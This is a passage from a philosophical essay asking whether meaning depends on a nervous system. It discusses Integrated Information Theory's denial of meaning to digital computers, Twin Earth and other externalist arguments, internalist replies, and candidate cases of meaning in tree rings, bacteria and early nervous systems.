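To apply the postulates, a researcher first needs to know how likely each state of the system is to lead to every other. In principle, she can find out by putting the system in each state in turn and recording what follows. She then calculates how much the present state of a set of units determines about that set's own past and future, and how much of this would be lost by cutting the set in two where the cut matters least. The amount lost is the set's integrated information, φₛ. Two units that each copy their own last state have a φₛ of zero because separating them changes nothing, while two units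 that copy each other have a φₛ above zero because separating them does change something. A set with a higher φₛ than any overlapping set is a complex, and according to IIT only a complex can be conscious.

The final step is to work out the structure of the complex. Each group of units that has its own cause and effect inside the complex contributes a "distinction". Its value, φ_d, is the smaller of the values for the cause and the effect. Where the causes or effects of several distinctions overlap, they form a "relation", with value φᵣ. According to IIT, the sum of these values, Φ = Σφ_d + Σφᵣ, is the amount of consciousness, and the arrangement of distinctions and relations is how the experience feels and therefore what it means.

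Shannon's measure doesn't take any of this into account. A word with a probability of 1/1,024 carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, whatever it means. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi add that an observer can often extract information from a system for which it means nothing, as when we tell the time from a tree's shadow. They say the same of parts of the brain, such as the cerebellum. It has about four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex, and researchers can work out from its activity what a person senses and does, yet people can lose all of it without much change in their experience. According to IIT, this is because the cerebellum is wired as separate modules that hardly affect one another.

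IIT has a clear answer to Newman, because its relations are causal and a researcher could in principle test for them by intervening. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) want a way to compare two structures that ignores how their units are labelled. But if labels make no difference, two sensations in perfectly symmetrical positions on the square of colours have the same kind of place in the structure. They could differ only in position, as two spots in an empty visual field do. IIT can therefore explain why red and green look so different only if the structure of colour experience is irregular.

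### Meaning without reference

*Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (Mayner, Juel and Tononi, 2024) uses a simulation to separate meaning from reference. The model system detects segments, which are rows of neighbouring active units on its sensory surface. In the first environment, a process produces segments three units long. In the second, processes produce only two-unit segments, which occasionally overlap and look like a three-unit segment. The third contains only random noise, which sometimes activates three neighbouring units by chance. The system enters the same state in all three cases, so according to IIT the meaning is the same, although only the first environment contains anything for it to refer to. The simulation illustrates what the theory implies but is not evidence that the theory is true.

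Mayner and colleagues hold that a stimulus triggers a meaning that the system's wiring supplies. They measure how strongly a stimulus triggers an internal state with a triggering coefficient, *t* = log₂(*p*/*q*) / log₂(1/*q*), where *p* is the probability of the state given that stimulus and *q* is its average probability over all possible stimuli. The coefficient is zero if *p* is no higher than *q*, 2/3 if *q* = 1/8 and *p* = 1/2, and 1 if the stimulus always produces the state. On their view, the states of a dreaming brain would have coefficients near zero, but the dream would be as meaningful as waking life.

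This fits the experience of dreaming, but we usually want a theory of meaning to explain error too. If Alice wakes from a dream still believing that her house is on fire, she is mistaken, and the structure in her brain does not explain why. Mayner and colleagues reply that evolution and learning shape a brain's wiring to suit its surroundings, so its meanings will often correspond to things that matter there. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi accept that the environment is partly responsible for meaning, but only historically. In Gross's terms, they think the world helps to cause meanings but is not part of what it is to have them. They could use that history to explain reference, but the explanation would no longer be internal.

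IIT does improve on Freeman's idea of harmony between two brains. Under IIT, Alice communicates her meaning to Bob if her message triggers a structure in his brain similar to the one in hers. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi contrast this with a channel between two minds that transmits every message perfectly but not its meaning, because the receiver thinks "tang" whenever the sender thinks "gnat". Nobody can yet compare these structures in real brains, because the number of possible groups of units is far too large. Similar structures would also not rule out every misunderstanding, since two people's thoughts of "next Friday" might feel almost exactly alike and still be about different days.

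### Why IIT denies meaning to digital computers

If meaning is a feeling, a system that feels nothing has no meaning of its own. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) compared a four-unit system with a computer that simulates it perfectly. The computer has 117 units, including a clock, a memory for the program and registers that hold the state of the simulation. It takes eight steps to calculate each change in the original system, but it goes through the same sequence of states as the original.

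By IIT's measures, the four units form one complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φₛ of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. Grouping its components into larger units does not change this. When the researchers programmed the computer to simulate a different four-unit system, its causal structure stayed much the same, because that structure depends on the hardware and not on the program. They argue that a larger computer of this design could simulate anything and would still break up in this way, because its signals all pass through a few bottlenecks.

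If Zaeemzadeh and Tononi are right, a chatbot running on such a computer could return the sentence "Your house is on fire" and mean nothing by it, however good its reasoning. They accept that someone might be able to find a description of the burning house in the machine's memory, but hold that the description would have meaning only for a conscious reader. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) notes that Tononi and Christof Koch extend this conclusion to a digital simulation that copies every neuron and synapse of a human brain.

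This claim is about wiring rather than living tissue. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Marshall and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to conventional computers and propose to study neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate those of brains.

### Objections to the theory

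John Searle has objected that information exists only relative to an observer, whereas consciousness does not. *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (2020) reports Koch and Tononi's reply that Searle's point applies to Shannon information, while information in their sense consists in differences a system makes to itself. This seems a fair answer, since whether one unit affects another does not depend on an observer.

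The unfolding argument, which Adrien Doerig and colleagues published in 2019, is harder to answer. Any network with loops can be replaced, over a limited period, by a larger network without loops that gives the same output for every input. According to IIT, the second network is not conscious, because no part of it affects an earlier part. But the two networks would behave identically, including in any reports they produced about experience. Scientists rely on what people say and do to find out what they experience, so experiments using this evidence could not show that IIT is right about the difference.

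Marshall and colleagues argue that researchers should test the theory on healthy adults, whose consciousness is not in doubt, and then extend it to other cases. This is reasonable, and we do something similar when we infer that newborn babies feel pain. But human tests mostly compare brains that differ in both behaviour and wiring, so they don't show which of the two matters, and the verdict on computers depends entirely on which one does.

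Another objection uses a thought experiment associated with the philosopher David Chalmers. In it, surgeons replace a woman's neurons, a few at a time, with radio links to a digital computer that calculates what each neuron would have done. Her behaviour never changes, and she keeps insisting that the sky looks blue. IIT implies that at some point she stops experiencing anything and her words lose the meaning they had for her, but she can never report this. Defenders of IIT accept this consequence. Many people will think it counts against the theory, although intuitions about such a strange case may not be reliable.

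The theory also attributes meaning where few people would expect it. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain, even if it did nothing useful. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. By the theory, the grid would then also have a great deal of meaning, even though it had no past or surroundings for that meaning to reflect.

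In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. Ruan and Li (2024), in *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory*, reject that label but identify a gap in the theory. They think much of the theory describes systems that are autonomous or have reached some critical level of complexity, and that showing these systems are conscious takes a further step. The account of meaning has the same gap, because even if a system has a rich causal structure, it isn't obvious that the structure feels like anything.

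### Tests on human brains

Some evidence does favour the general idea. IIT predicted that consciousness requires a brain that is both integrated and able to enter many different states. Researchers then developed an index of this combination by stimulating the brain with a magnetic pulse and measuring the complexity of the response. Marshall and colleagues report that the index reliably separates conscious from unconscious states in sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury, but acknowledge that advocates of many newer theories also claim to explain this result. The index also measures only whether someone is conscious, not what her experience means.

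The largest direct test is *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). It compared IIT with global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that consciousness arises when the brain broadcasts information widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors outside the head or, in 34 patients, electrodes inside the skull.

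IIT predicted fairly well where the brain holds information about what a person sees. A computer could tell faces from objects with over 95 per cent accuracy using electrodes towards the back of the brain, compared with about 70 per cent using prefrontal ones. The electrodes towards the back also let it tell which way a face was pointing, but the prefrontal ones did not. However, the researchers had agreed beforehand that this test was not critical for IIT, which concerns information for the brain itself rather than information an observer can extract.

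The timing results were mixed for IIT, which predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the experience. It did at 25 of 657 electrodes there, and information about whether the person was seeing a face or an object also lasted. But information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even when the face was still on the screen. The rival theory did worse. It predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern.

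IIT failed its third test, the one most relevant to its account of meaning. It predicted that early visual areas would stay synchronised with areas that respond to faces or objects for as long as the person saw the picture. Ferrante and colleagues found only brief synchronisation, mostly at lower frequencies than IIT predicted. Using a second method, they did find links at the predicted frequencies between early areas and those that respond to objects, but these were also brief. They concluded that the lack of lasting synchronisation contradicts the claim that connections within the network specify consciousness.

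Defenders of IIT can reply that the electrodes were too sparse. One analysis of links with early visual areas relied on 30 face-selective electrodes in only four patients. The magnetic recordings covered many more people and did not show the predicted pattern either, but they are less precise. Ferrante and colleagues also point out that supporters of either theory could keep its mathematical core and change their view of how the brain implements it. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the consortium declined to give an overall verdict, and supporters of the rival theory have published their own reading of the data. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) set out a plan to extend the comparison to mice and non-human primates.

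A planned experiment on the blind spot, the patch of each eye that has no light receptors, would come closer than any of these predictions to directly testing whether relations inside the brain fix what an experience is like. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes IIT's prediction that differences in how neurons are connected should distort the space a person sees, even where the neurons are inactive. If perceived distances around the blind spot followed the connections, that would be good evidence for something like Hayek's theory of sensory qualities, at least for how space looks.

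## Does the world outside the head help to fix what words mean?

Even if researchers mapped every relation inside someone's brain, they might still be unable to work out what that person's words refer to. The American philosophers Hilary Putnam, Saul Kripke and Tyler Burge argued for this in the 1970s. They imagined people who are alike in every relevant way inside but mean different things because their surroundings or histories differ. Their arguments convinced many philosophers, and one of them, Sarah Sawyer, said in the New Statesman (2025) that "We're all externalists now." She was exaggerating, since some linguists and philosophers still defend the view that meanings are in the head.

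### Water on Twin Earth

In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) attacked two assumptions that he thought philosophers had never questioned. The first is that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state, by which he meant a state that a person could be in regardless of what else existed. Being jealous of a neighbour does not qualify, because it requires a neighbour. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things it applies to. If both assumptions were true, two people in the same psychological state could not use the same word for different things.

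Twin Earth is his counterexample. It is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like H₂O. In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth have exactly similar thoughts and feelings when they say "water". But Oscar's word applies to H₂O and his counterpart's to XYZ, so at least one of the two assumptions is false.

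This argument depends on the premise that "water" already applied only to H₂O in 1750, before anyone knew what water was made of. Putnam defends the premise by considering how we teach the word. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means the liquid in the glass and anything else that is the same liquid, and scientists can take a long time to find out what counts as the same liquid. He also imagines Archimedes with a piece of metal that passes every ancient test for gold but has a different structure. Archimedes would have called it gold, and Putnam thinks he would have been wrong. If we had shown Archimedes that it behaved differently from the other metal he called gold, for example by separating into two metals when it melted, he would probably have agreed.

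The word's extension also depends on what the local samples are made of. "Jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ chemically but have the same texture. Putnam says in his 1975 essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"* that if Earth had had plenty of both H₂O and XYZ, there would have been two kinds of water.

Some critics object that Oscar's counterpart cannot be an exact duplicate, because human bodies consist largely of water. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this problem. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and thought of each only as a common deciduous tree. Even so, when he said "elm" he was talking about elms. Suppose that people on Twin Earth swap the two words, and that Putnam has a molecule-for-molecule duplicate there. The duplicate means beeches by "elm". The two men differ only in how the people around them, including those who can identify trees, use the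 word.

A man can buy a gold ring and talk about gold without being able to recognise it, because he can rely on people who test metals. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. He thought philosophers had treated words like hammers, which one person can use alone, when many are more like steamships, which need a crew.

### A name and its history

Kripke argued for a similar conclusion about names in his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. He rejected the theory that a name refers to whoever fits the description a speaker associates with it. Suppose that all a student believes about Kurt Gödel is that he proved arithmetic to be incomplete. Kripke imagined that an obscure man called Schmidt had found the proof, and that Gödel had published Schmidt's manuscript as his own. According to the description theory, when the student says "Gödel", she is talking about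 Schmidt. Kripke thought it was clear that she is talking about Gödel and has a false belief about him.

He proposed instead that speakers pass a name along a chain. Parents name a baby, other people learn the name from them, and each new speaker intends to use it for the same person as the speaker she learned it from. The student refers to Gödel because her chain leads back to him, even if everything she believes about him is false.

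Kripke's chains also allow a case like Twin Earth. Two children each overhear part of a conversation about somebody called Aristotle, and each remembers only that he was a famous Greek. One conversation was about the philosopher, and the other about the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. If both children later ask whether Aristotle was rich, they are asking about different men, although what they remember is the same.

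A chain of use leading back to a name's origin does not always settle what the name refers to. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, and that Marco Polo apparently mistook it for the name of the island. The chain leads back to the mainland, but we now use the name for the island. Kripke had said that he was offering a better picture rather than a complete theory, and this example shows that later use matters as well as origins. The example gives little help to the description theory, because how generations of mapmakers used the name is also outside any one speaker's head.

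### Arthritis in the thigh

Burge's paper *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) argues that the brain alone does not fix what a person thinks. Gross credits it with extending Putnam's externalism to thoughts. An internalist could accept the earlier points about words and still reject this extension.

Burge describes a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it. He comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh, and he tells his doctor. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts that he was wrong. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same physical history and the same sensations, in a community where people use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. What he tells the doctor there is true. Nobody in that community has our concept of arthritis, so he has a different belief from the one he has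 in our community, although nothing inside him is different.

The most doubtful premise is that the real patient had a false belief about arthritis, given that he did not fully understand what arthritis is. An internalist can say that he had a private concept covering both joints and thighs, and that his only mistake was about which word to use for it. But when the doctor corrects him, the patient accepts that he was wrong about his illness. He does not reply that he meant something else by "arthritis" and still has it in his thigh. Burge also seems to be right that we usually describe people's beliefs using the standard meanings of their words, even when they only partly understand those words. Whether psychologists should do the same is a further question.

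Freeman could not explain why the small girl who called a fox a dog was wrong before anyone corrected her. If Burge is right, she was wrong because she was using her community's word and, with it, her community's concept.

### What the arguments do not show

The three arguments, if they succeed, show that what is inside a person's head is not enough to fix what she means. They do not show that meanings are objects in the environment. Putnam did not identify a word's meaning with any object. He proposed that we describe it by a list with at least four entries:

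| Entry | "Water" on Earth | "Water" on Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Mass noun | Mass noun |
| Category | Natural kind, liquid | Natural kind, liquid |
| Stereotype | Colourless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching | Colourless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching |
| Extension | H₂O, give or take impurities | XYZ, give or take impurities |

Everything except the extension describes what an individual speaker knows. Even on Putnam's account, then, much of a word's meaning is in the head.

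The arguments also do not show that brains are unnecessary. Without speakers, a lake of XYZ would not give the word "water" a meaning. The people in Kripke's chains need brains to hear names, remember them and intend to use them as others do. Davidson compared thoughts to sunburn, which is on the skin even though a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it.

### Searle's reply

John Searle accepted that Oscar and his counterpart refer to different liquids but denied that this takes meaning out of the head. Wenzel explains and defends Searle's view in *Where After All Are the Meanings?*. When Oscar looks at a glass and calls its contents water, his state of mind sets the condition that the liquid must be the same kind of stuff as whatever is causing this very experience. His counterpart has a separate, though exactly similar, experience, so his condition picks out a different liquid.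 Similarly, a detective can refer to Brown's murderer without knowing who he is, because she has enough in her head to start a search and to recognise when it has succeeded.

Wenzel also imagines that someone secretly replaces a man's girlfriend with a perfect copy. The man doesn't notice, but if he found out, he would be distressed and want to know what had happened to the real woman. Wenzel concludes that the man meant the original woman all along and that this intention was in his head.

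Michael Devitt dismissed Searle's theory as "magic", because it is unclear how something in the head could single out one liquid or one woman. Oscar and his counterpart both have in mind the liquid that is causing "this" experience, so they apply the same rule. They differ in which experience each is having and which liquid caused it. Wenzel's example is open to the same reply. If another man had spent those years with the copy and had exactly similar memories, he would mean the copy, and the two men would differ only in which woman each had been with. Searle is probably right that a speaker's intentions help to determine which facts about the world matter. But such a rule does not by itself determine which liquid Oscar means, because that also depends on which liquid caused his experience.

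An internalist might also point out that Putnam knew one difference between elms and beeches, since he knew that elms are not beeches. But his duplicate knows this too, and it doesn't show which tree is which. Similarly, the distance between red and green doesn't show which of two brain states is red.

### Is a cup of tea a cup of water?

Noam Chomsky and Paul Pietroski reject Putnam's other assumption, that a word's meaning determines what it applies to. Their main evidence is that people do not use "water" for everything that is mostly H₂O. In *Semantic Internalism*, Pietroski quotes an example from Chomsky. If someone dips a tea bag into a cup of tap water, it becomes a cup of tea. But if the water company has added tea to the reservoir as a purifier, a cup filled from the tap is a cup of water, even if a chemist could find no difference between the two.

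According to Pietroski, tea is 99.7 per cent H₂O, while the water from his own well is 99.4 per cent. Sea water is about 96.5 per cent H₂O and Bud Light is 95 per cent, so sea water is closer in H₂O content to the beer than to pure H₂O. What counts as water seems to depend partly on where a liquid came from and what it is for.

Many words also have several related senses. A door can be something a person knocks on or something she walks through. France is hexagonal and France is a republic, but it sounds odd to call it a hexagonal republic. Chomsky quotes newspaper reports about a town called Chelsea that was preparing to move to another site, which would be hard to make sense of if the town were just a place. Pietroski proposes that a word's meaning is an instruction to fetch a concept from an address in memory that may hold several. "Book" can fetch a concept of physical copies or one of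 the text they share. On his account, the meaning of a phrase is an instruction to combine the concepts its words fetch.

This theory fits what speakers know about sentences. "The duck is ready to eat" can mean either that the duck is ready to eat something or that it is ready to be eaten. "Darcy is eager to please" has only one meaning, in which Darcy does the pleasing. English speakers know this without having studied it, and their knowledge doesn't depend on the chemistry of their surroundings.

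The examples count strongly against the idea that each word has a single fixed extension, but less strongly against externalism. Putnam allowed that "water" has other senses, and that someone who uses XYZ as water may sometimes call it water. His argument needs only one sense in which Oscar and his counterpart use the word for different things. Pietroski accepts that we can use "water" to express a scientific concept that applies only to H₂O. He denies that this concept is the word's meaning, but the brain alone may still not fix the concept. It is also unclear whether Chomsky's two cups support internalism. They differ in their history and in why people put the tea there, and a guest handed one may not know its history or why the tea was put there.

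### Meanings as mental structures

The linguist Ray Jackendoff and the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors give more detailed accounts of what the concepts might be. Žanić (2021) compares them in *The geometry vs. the algebra of meaning*. Jackendoff builds meanings out of a small stock of basic concepts such as CAUSE and BE. "Curiosity killed the cat" becomes, roughly, "curiosity caused the cat to come to be dead", which implies that the cat is dead. Gärdenfors treats concepts as regions in spaces whose dimensions are ways things can be similar. "Red" corresponds to a region of colour space, and any shade between two shades of red is also red. "Apple" corresponds to a set of regions for colour, shape, taste and so on. The regions for "Granny Smith" lie inside those for "apple", which explains why a Granny Smith is a kind of apple.

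Žanić prefers Jackendoff's theory, partly because of the philosopher Christopher Gauker's objection to Gärdenfors. In Gärdenfors's theory, individual cats are points in a space. If a friend tells you that some cats like milk, you should move some of those points into the region for liking milk, but you don't know which ones.

Both theories could be good accounts of how people understand and combine words, but neither explains what makes Oscar's word apply to H₂O, since his counterpart has the same structures. Jackendoff says we refer to the world as we conceptualise it, and judge a sentence true or false by comparing it with that world. But if the woman who smelled smoke mistook a bonfire for a house fire, her thought would match the world as she conceptualised it and still be false.

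According to Gross, Jackendoff denies that words are about things in the world, because nobody can explain this relation in physical terms. Externalists reply that a concept can be useful in a science before anyone has explained it physically, as the concept of a gene was. They also argue that we need this relation to explain why language is useful. If you tell a friend that you will leave the keys under the mat, she finds them there because your words were about those keys and that mat. Gross also quotes the philosopher Robert Stainton, who points out that someone who promises to plant two beeches cannot keep the promise by planting two elms.

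An internalist can reply that people's thoughts are about keys and trees but their words are not. This is a reasonable position on what linguists should study. But she then has to explain how a thought comes to be about beeches, and Burge's argument applies directly to thoughts.

### Narrow content as a compromise

Many philosophers have tried to give each side part of what it wants. They distinguish wide content, which depends on a person's surroundings, from narrow content, which any two physical duplicates share. One way to define narrow content comes from an idea of David Lewis's that Putnam describes. Lewis thought of the meaning of "water" as a function, which is a rule that takes a speaker's situation as its input and gives an extension as its output:

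*f*(Earth) = H₂O and *f*(Twin Earth) = XYZ.

Oscar and his counterpart have the same function in their heads, and the world supplies the input. The word "I" works this way, since it has one rule for everybody but refers to whoever says it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor later proposed a similar account of thoughts.

Narrow content is attractive because it seems to explain what people do. If someone swapped the two Oscars in the night, each would go to the tap in the morning just as the other would have. It would be strange if psychologists had to explain the same movements by different beliefs. But Putnam thought restricting psychology to such states was worthwhile only if they obeyed laws of their own, and that centuries of failure to find such laws suggested they did not.

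Defenders of narrow content have trouble saying what it is. If the narrow content of "water" is "the clear liquid that people drink around here", we can ask whether "liquid" and "drink" also depend on the speaker's surroundings. Putnam thought that even "hydrogen" and "yellow" do, so it may be impossible to replace every such word with one that does not. Defenders also have to accept the odd result that, for a speaker who, like Putnam, cannot tell an elm from a beech, the two words have the same narrow content or differ only in their sound. If narrow content is instead a function from situations to extensions, it is not true or false until someone supplies a situation, so it cannot by itself explain how a person can be mistaken.

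Externalists face a difficulty too. Putnam accepts that a man who speaks English and German could understand both "beech" and *Buche* without realising that they mean the same. He might see a sign and believe that a tree is a beech, but have no opinion about whether it is a *Buche*. The two words have the same extension, so something in his head has to account for the difference.

Externalists must also explain how people know their own thoughts. Suppose someone moved Oscar to Twin Earth while he slept, and he lived there for forty years. Many externalists think his word "water" would gradually come to mean XYZ without his noticing. The usual reply is that Oscar can always know what he is thinking now, because his thought about his own thought depends on the same surroundings as the thought itself. But he could not tell by introspection whether he still had the beliefs about water that he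 had when he was young.

Externalists also need to say which outside facts matter. Oscar learned the word "water" from encounters with water, but these were also encounters with liquids, cups and the contents of taps. Putnam answers that a sample counts as the same liquid if it shares the important physical properties, and he admits that what is important depends on people's interests. Those interests are at least partly in people's heads, so his account needs what is inside the head as much as what is outside it.

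### How much of the nervous-system view survives?

Externalism contradicts the claim that a brain by itself fixes everything its states mean. It also conflicts with Freeman's view that no two people can have the same meaning. A fisherman and a chemist have had very different experiences of water, but they can both refer to it and disagree about it.

Freeman might reply that he already makes meaning depend on history. But he thinks an animal's history matters through the connections it leaves in the brain, and two duplicates have the same connections whatever their pasts. For Kripke, part of the history that matters may have left no trace in the speaker. The two children who heard about different Aristotles could have had the same connections and still have been talking about different men.

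The rest of the nervous-system view is compatible with externalism. An externalist can agree that thoughts occur in brains, that animals develop concepts by acting and learning, and that ink on paper would mean nothing if nobody had ever written or read. Putnam, Kripke and Burge give no reason to think that something without a nervous system can or cannot have meaning, because everyone in their examples has one.

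## Can there be meaning where there is no nervous system?

Tree stumps and bacteria have no nervous systems, so we can use them to test whether meaning requires one. The possibility of error is the hardest thing to find in them. A thought can be false, so a state that could never be wrong lacks at least one feature of a thought.

### What tree rings mean

A tree usually adds one ring a year in places with one annual growing season. In Grice's natural sense of "means", a stump with 80 rings means that the tree lived for 80 years. Nobody meant anything by the rings. Grice points out that we cannot put a natural meaning in quotation marks, so we cannot say that the stump means "eighty years", though we can say that a bus conductor's bell means "the bus is full".

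The American philosopher Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, describes such connections more exactly. He wanted to explain how some physical systems, typically those with brains, come to interpret things, so he could not begin by assuming an interpreter. He treated information as something that existed before there were any minds, and as the raw material of minds. On his definition, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

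P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is what the receiver already knows. Suppose a forester knows that someone felled the tree in 2020. By counting 80 rings she gets the information that it began to grow in about 1940, while a hiker who doesn't know the date gets only the tree's age. The stump carries no information about a neighbour who happens to be 80, because the number of rings does not depend on her age.

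A tree may add no ring in a severe drought, and an interrupted season can leave two. Suppose that only 94 of every 100 stumps with 80 rings came from trees that were exactly 80. Then, by Dretske's definition, the rings do not carry the information that this tree was 80. He was this strict partly because he thought information should survive copying. If the forester's figure is right 94 per cent of the time, and a clerk copies her figures correctly 94 per cent of the time, the clerk's figure may be right only 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 88 per cent of the time. If the threshold were 90 per cent, each step would pass the information on, but the clerk's figure might not carry it. Dretske also wanted information to be enough for knowledge. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones cannot know that it is red until she looks.

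In *Probability and information*, the philosopher Suppes thought that requiring a probability of 1 was a mistake, but not one that ruined the project. One objection is that hardly anything is that certain. Dretske answers that we always hold some conditions fixed, just as we call a refrigerator empty without counting the air in it. If we assume ordinary weather, the rings carry information about the tree's age. He admits that what we hold fixed is partly a practical matter, which makes information a little less independent of us than he wanted, even though tree rings existed long before anyone counted them.

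The main difficulty is that information, like natural meaning, cannot be false. If droughts leave an 80-year-old tree with 78 rings and a forester concludes that it was 78, the error is in her conclusion, not in the rings. Another difficulty is that a signal carries information that the corresponding belief can leave out. Any signal that carries the information that a glass contains water also carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms, because water always does, but a child can believe that the glass contains water without ever having heard of oxygen.

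Grice explained false meanings by what people intend. A photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X will make Mr X suspicious even if Grice left it in the room by accident. A drawing of the same scene will do so only if Mr X realises that Grice meant to tell him something. The drawing can be a lie, but only because someone with a mind drew it. If error always depends on a mind in this way, tree rings do not count against the nervous-system view.

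### What a log offers

Gibson's affordances seem closer to what matters to an animal. An adult can sit on a fallen log half a metre high, a toddler can climb it and a beetle can shelter under it. Gibson held that these possibilities are there to be perceived, whether or not an animal needs or notices them.

It seems more natural to treat an affordance as a relation between the log and the animals that actually exist than as something the log would have without any animals. The log could still support the hikers after they go home, just as salt in a dry cupboard is still soluble. We could say the same of a log in a world where nothing had ever evolved legs, but in that sense every object offers something to countless creatures that will never exist, and it is hard to see why this should count as meaning. If affordances are relations to actual animals, they depend on those animals, but often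 more on their weight and leg length than on their brains. The log also gives moss, which has no nervous system, a place to grow.

Jon Barwise and John Perry, in their book *Situations and Attitudes* (1983), also placed meaning in the interaction between living things and their surroundings. They started from regular connections between kinds of situation, such as that between smoke and fire. A creature attuned to a connection can use it, which is why smoke can mean fire to a dog but nothing to a goldfish. Freeman could say that the attunement is in the dog's brain, but it would be useless if smoke did not usually come from fires, so the brain is only part of the explanation.

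Affordances, like tree rings, cannot be false. Thin ice does not afford walking, even if it looks solid. A man who steps on it has misjudged it, so the error is again made by an animal with a brain.

### Sugar for a bacterium

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has no neurons, but it can find food. It swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. When the sugar concentration rises, it tumbles less often, so it gradually moves to where there is more sugar.

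The biologist Francisco Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson used this kind of example to argue that meaning begins with life. Sugar is food for the bacterium, rather than just a molecule, because the bacterium uses it to maintain and rebuild itself and would otherwise die. They call this way of relating to the world sense-making. Sugar isn't food for a grain of sand in the same water, because nothing can go well or badly for the sand.

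This is a plausible account of the simplest way in which something can matter, and it does not need a brain. Critics can reply that "matter" is only a figure of speech here, since nobody knows whether a bacterium feels anything. The example also does little to explain reference. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some sugar-like chemicals that it cannot use as food. A chemist could explain this movement by which molecules fit the bacterium's receptors, without saying that it mistook the chemicals for food. To call the movement a mistake, we need a reason to say that the receptors are there to find food.

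Living cells may also contain symbols that no observer put there. Searle argued that nothing physical is a symbol unless someone treats it as one. Thompson (1997), in *Symbol Grounding*, replies with the example of DNA, in which groups of three chemical units specify which amino acid a cell adds to a protein. On his account, biologists found this code in the cell's own chemistry rather than assigning it. This seems a good reply to Searle, but it doesn't address whether a cell can be right or wrong about anything outside itself.

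### What the first nervous systems did

If a bacterium can find food without neurons, why did nervous systems evolve? The traditional answer, which goes back to Descartes, is that they connect the senses to the muscles. *Is Empiricism Empirically False?* (Miłkowski, 2017) draws on an alternative, the philosopher Fred Keijzer's skin-brain thesis. A multicellular animal can move by muscle only if large sheets of contracting cells act together. Keijzer thinks nerve cells first evolved to coordinate these sheets, before they served specialised sense organs.

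There is some evidence for this. Simple nervous systems are diffuse nets, whereas we might expect separate lines from senses to muscles to form bundles. Many of the molecules that neurons use also occur in other cells, and some organisms without nervous systems show behaviour at least as complex as that of animals with simple ones. De Wiljes and colleagues simulated a tube-shaped animal covered in excitable cells, which fired spontaneously and passed chemical signals to their neighbours. The cells roughly coordinated the whole body without sensory input or special wiring.

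The simulation shows that such coordination is possible, but not that animals evolved this way. The original function of nervous systems also does not limit what they do now, and Keijzer's supporters accept that most nervous systems now respond to the senses. But if he is right, the earliest neurons solved a problem that comes with having a larger body, which a bacterium does not have. That weakens the case that meaning began with neurons.

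Miłkowski goes further and argues that an animal could have a minimal kind of knowledge without any sense organs. This is harder to accept, because a body that only coordinates its own muscles has no state that could be wrong about its surroundings. His claim is more plausible if, as Keijzer suggests, an animal can detect the shape of a surface from how its muscles contract against it, but then the animal is sensing without specialised organs.

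### Functions that can fail

A damaged heart that no longer pumps still has the function of pumping. Teleosemantics relies on functions like this to explain error without presupposing a mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), defenders of teleosemantics usually say that a part's function is what natural selection favoured earlier parts of the same type for doing. Many also allow functions that come from learning.

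A thing can persist because of its effects without having those effects as its function. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a man gripping a pole that carries an electric current. His grip lets the current flow, and the current prevents him from letting go. But letting the current flow is not the function of his grip, because the grip was not selected for that effect.

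Dretske first used this approach to explain how learning makes error possible. A patch of blue ink on a map means water, even if the mapmaker has put a lake in the wrong place, because mapmakers use blue ink to carry that information. Learning can give a brain state such a role without anyone assigning it. Suppose a child learns to recognise birds from examples and corrections, and develops an internal state that responds to birds. If she then sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has set off a state that developed to carry the information that something is a bird, so her belief is false. If the state meant whatever set it off, it would mean "bird or aeroplane" and could never be wrong.

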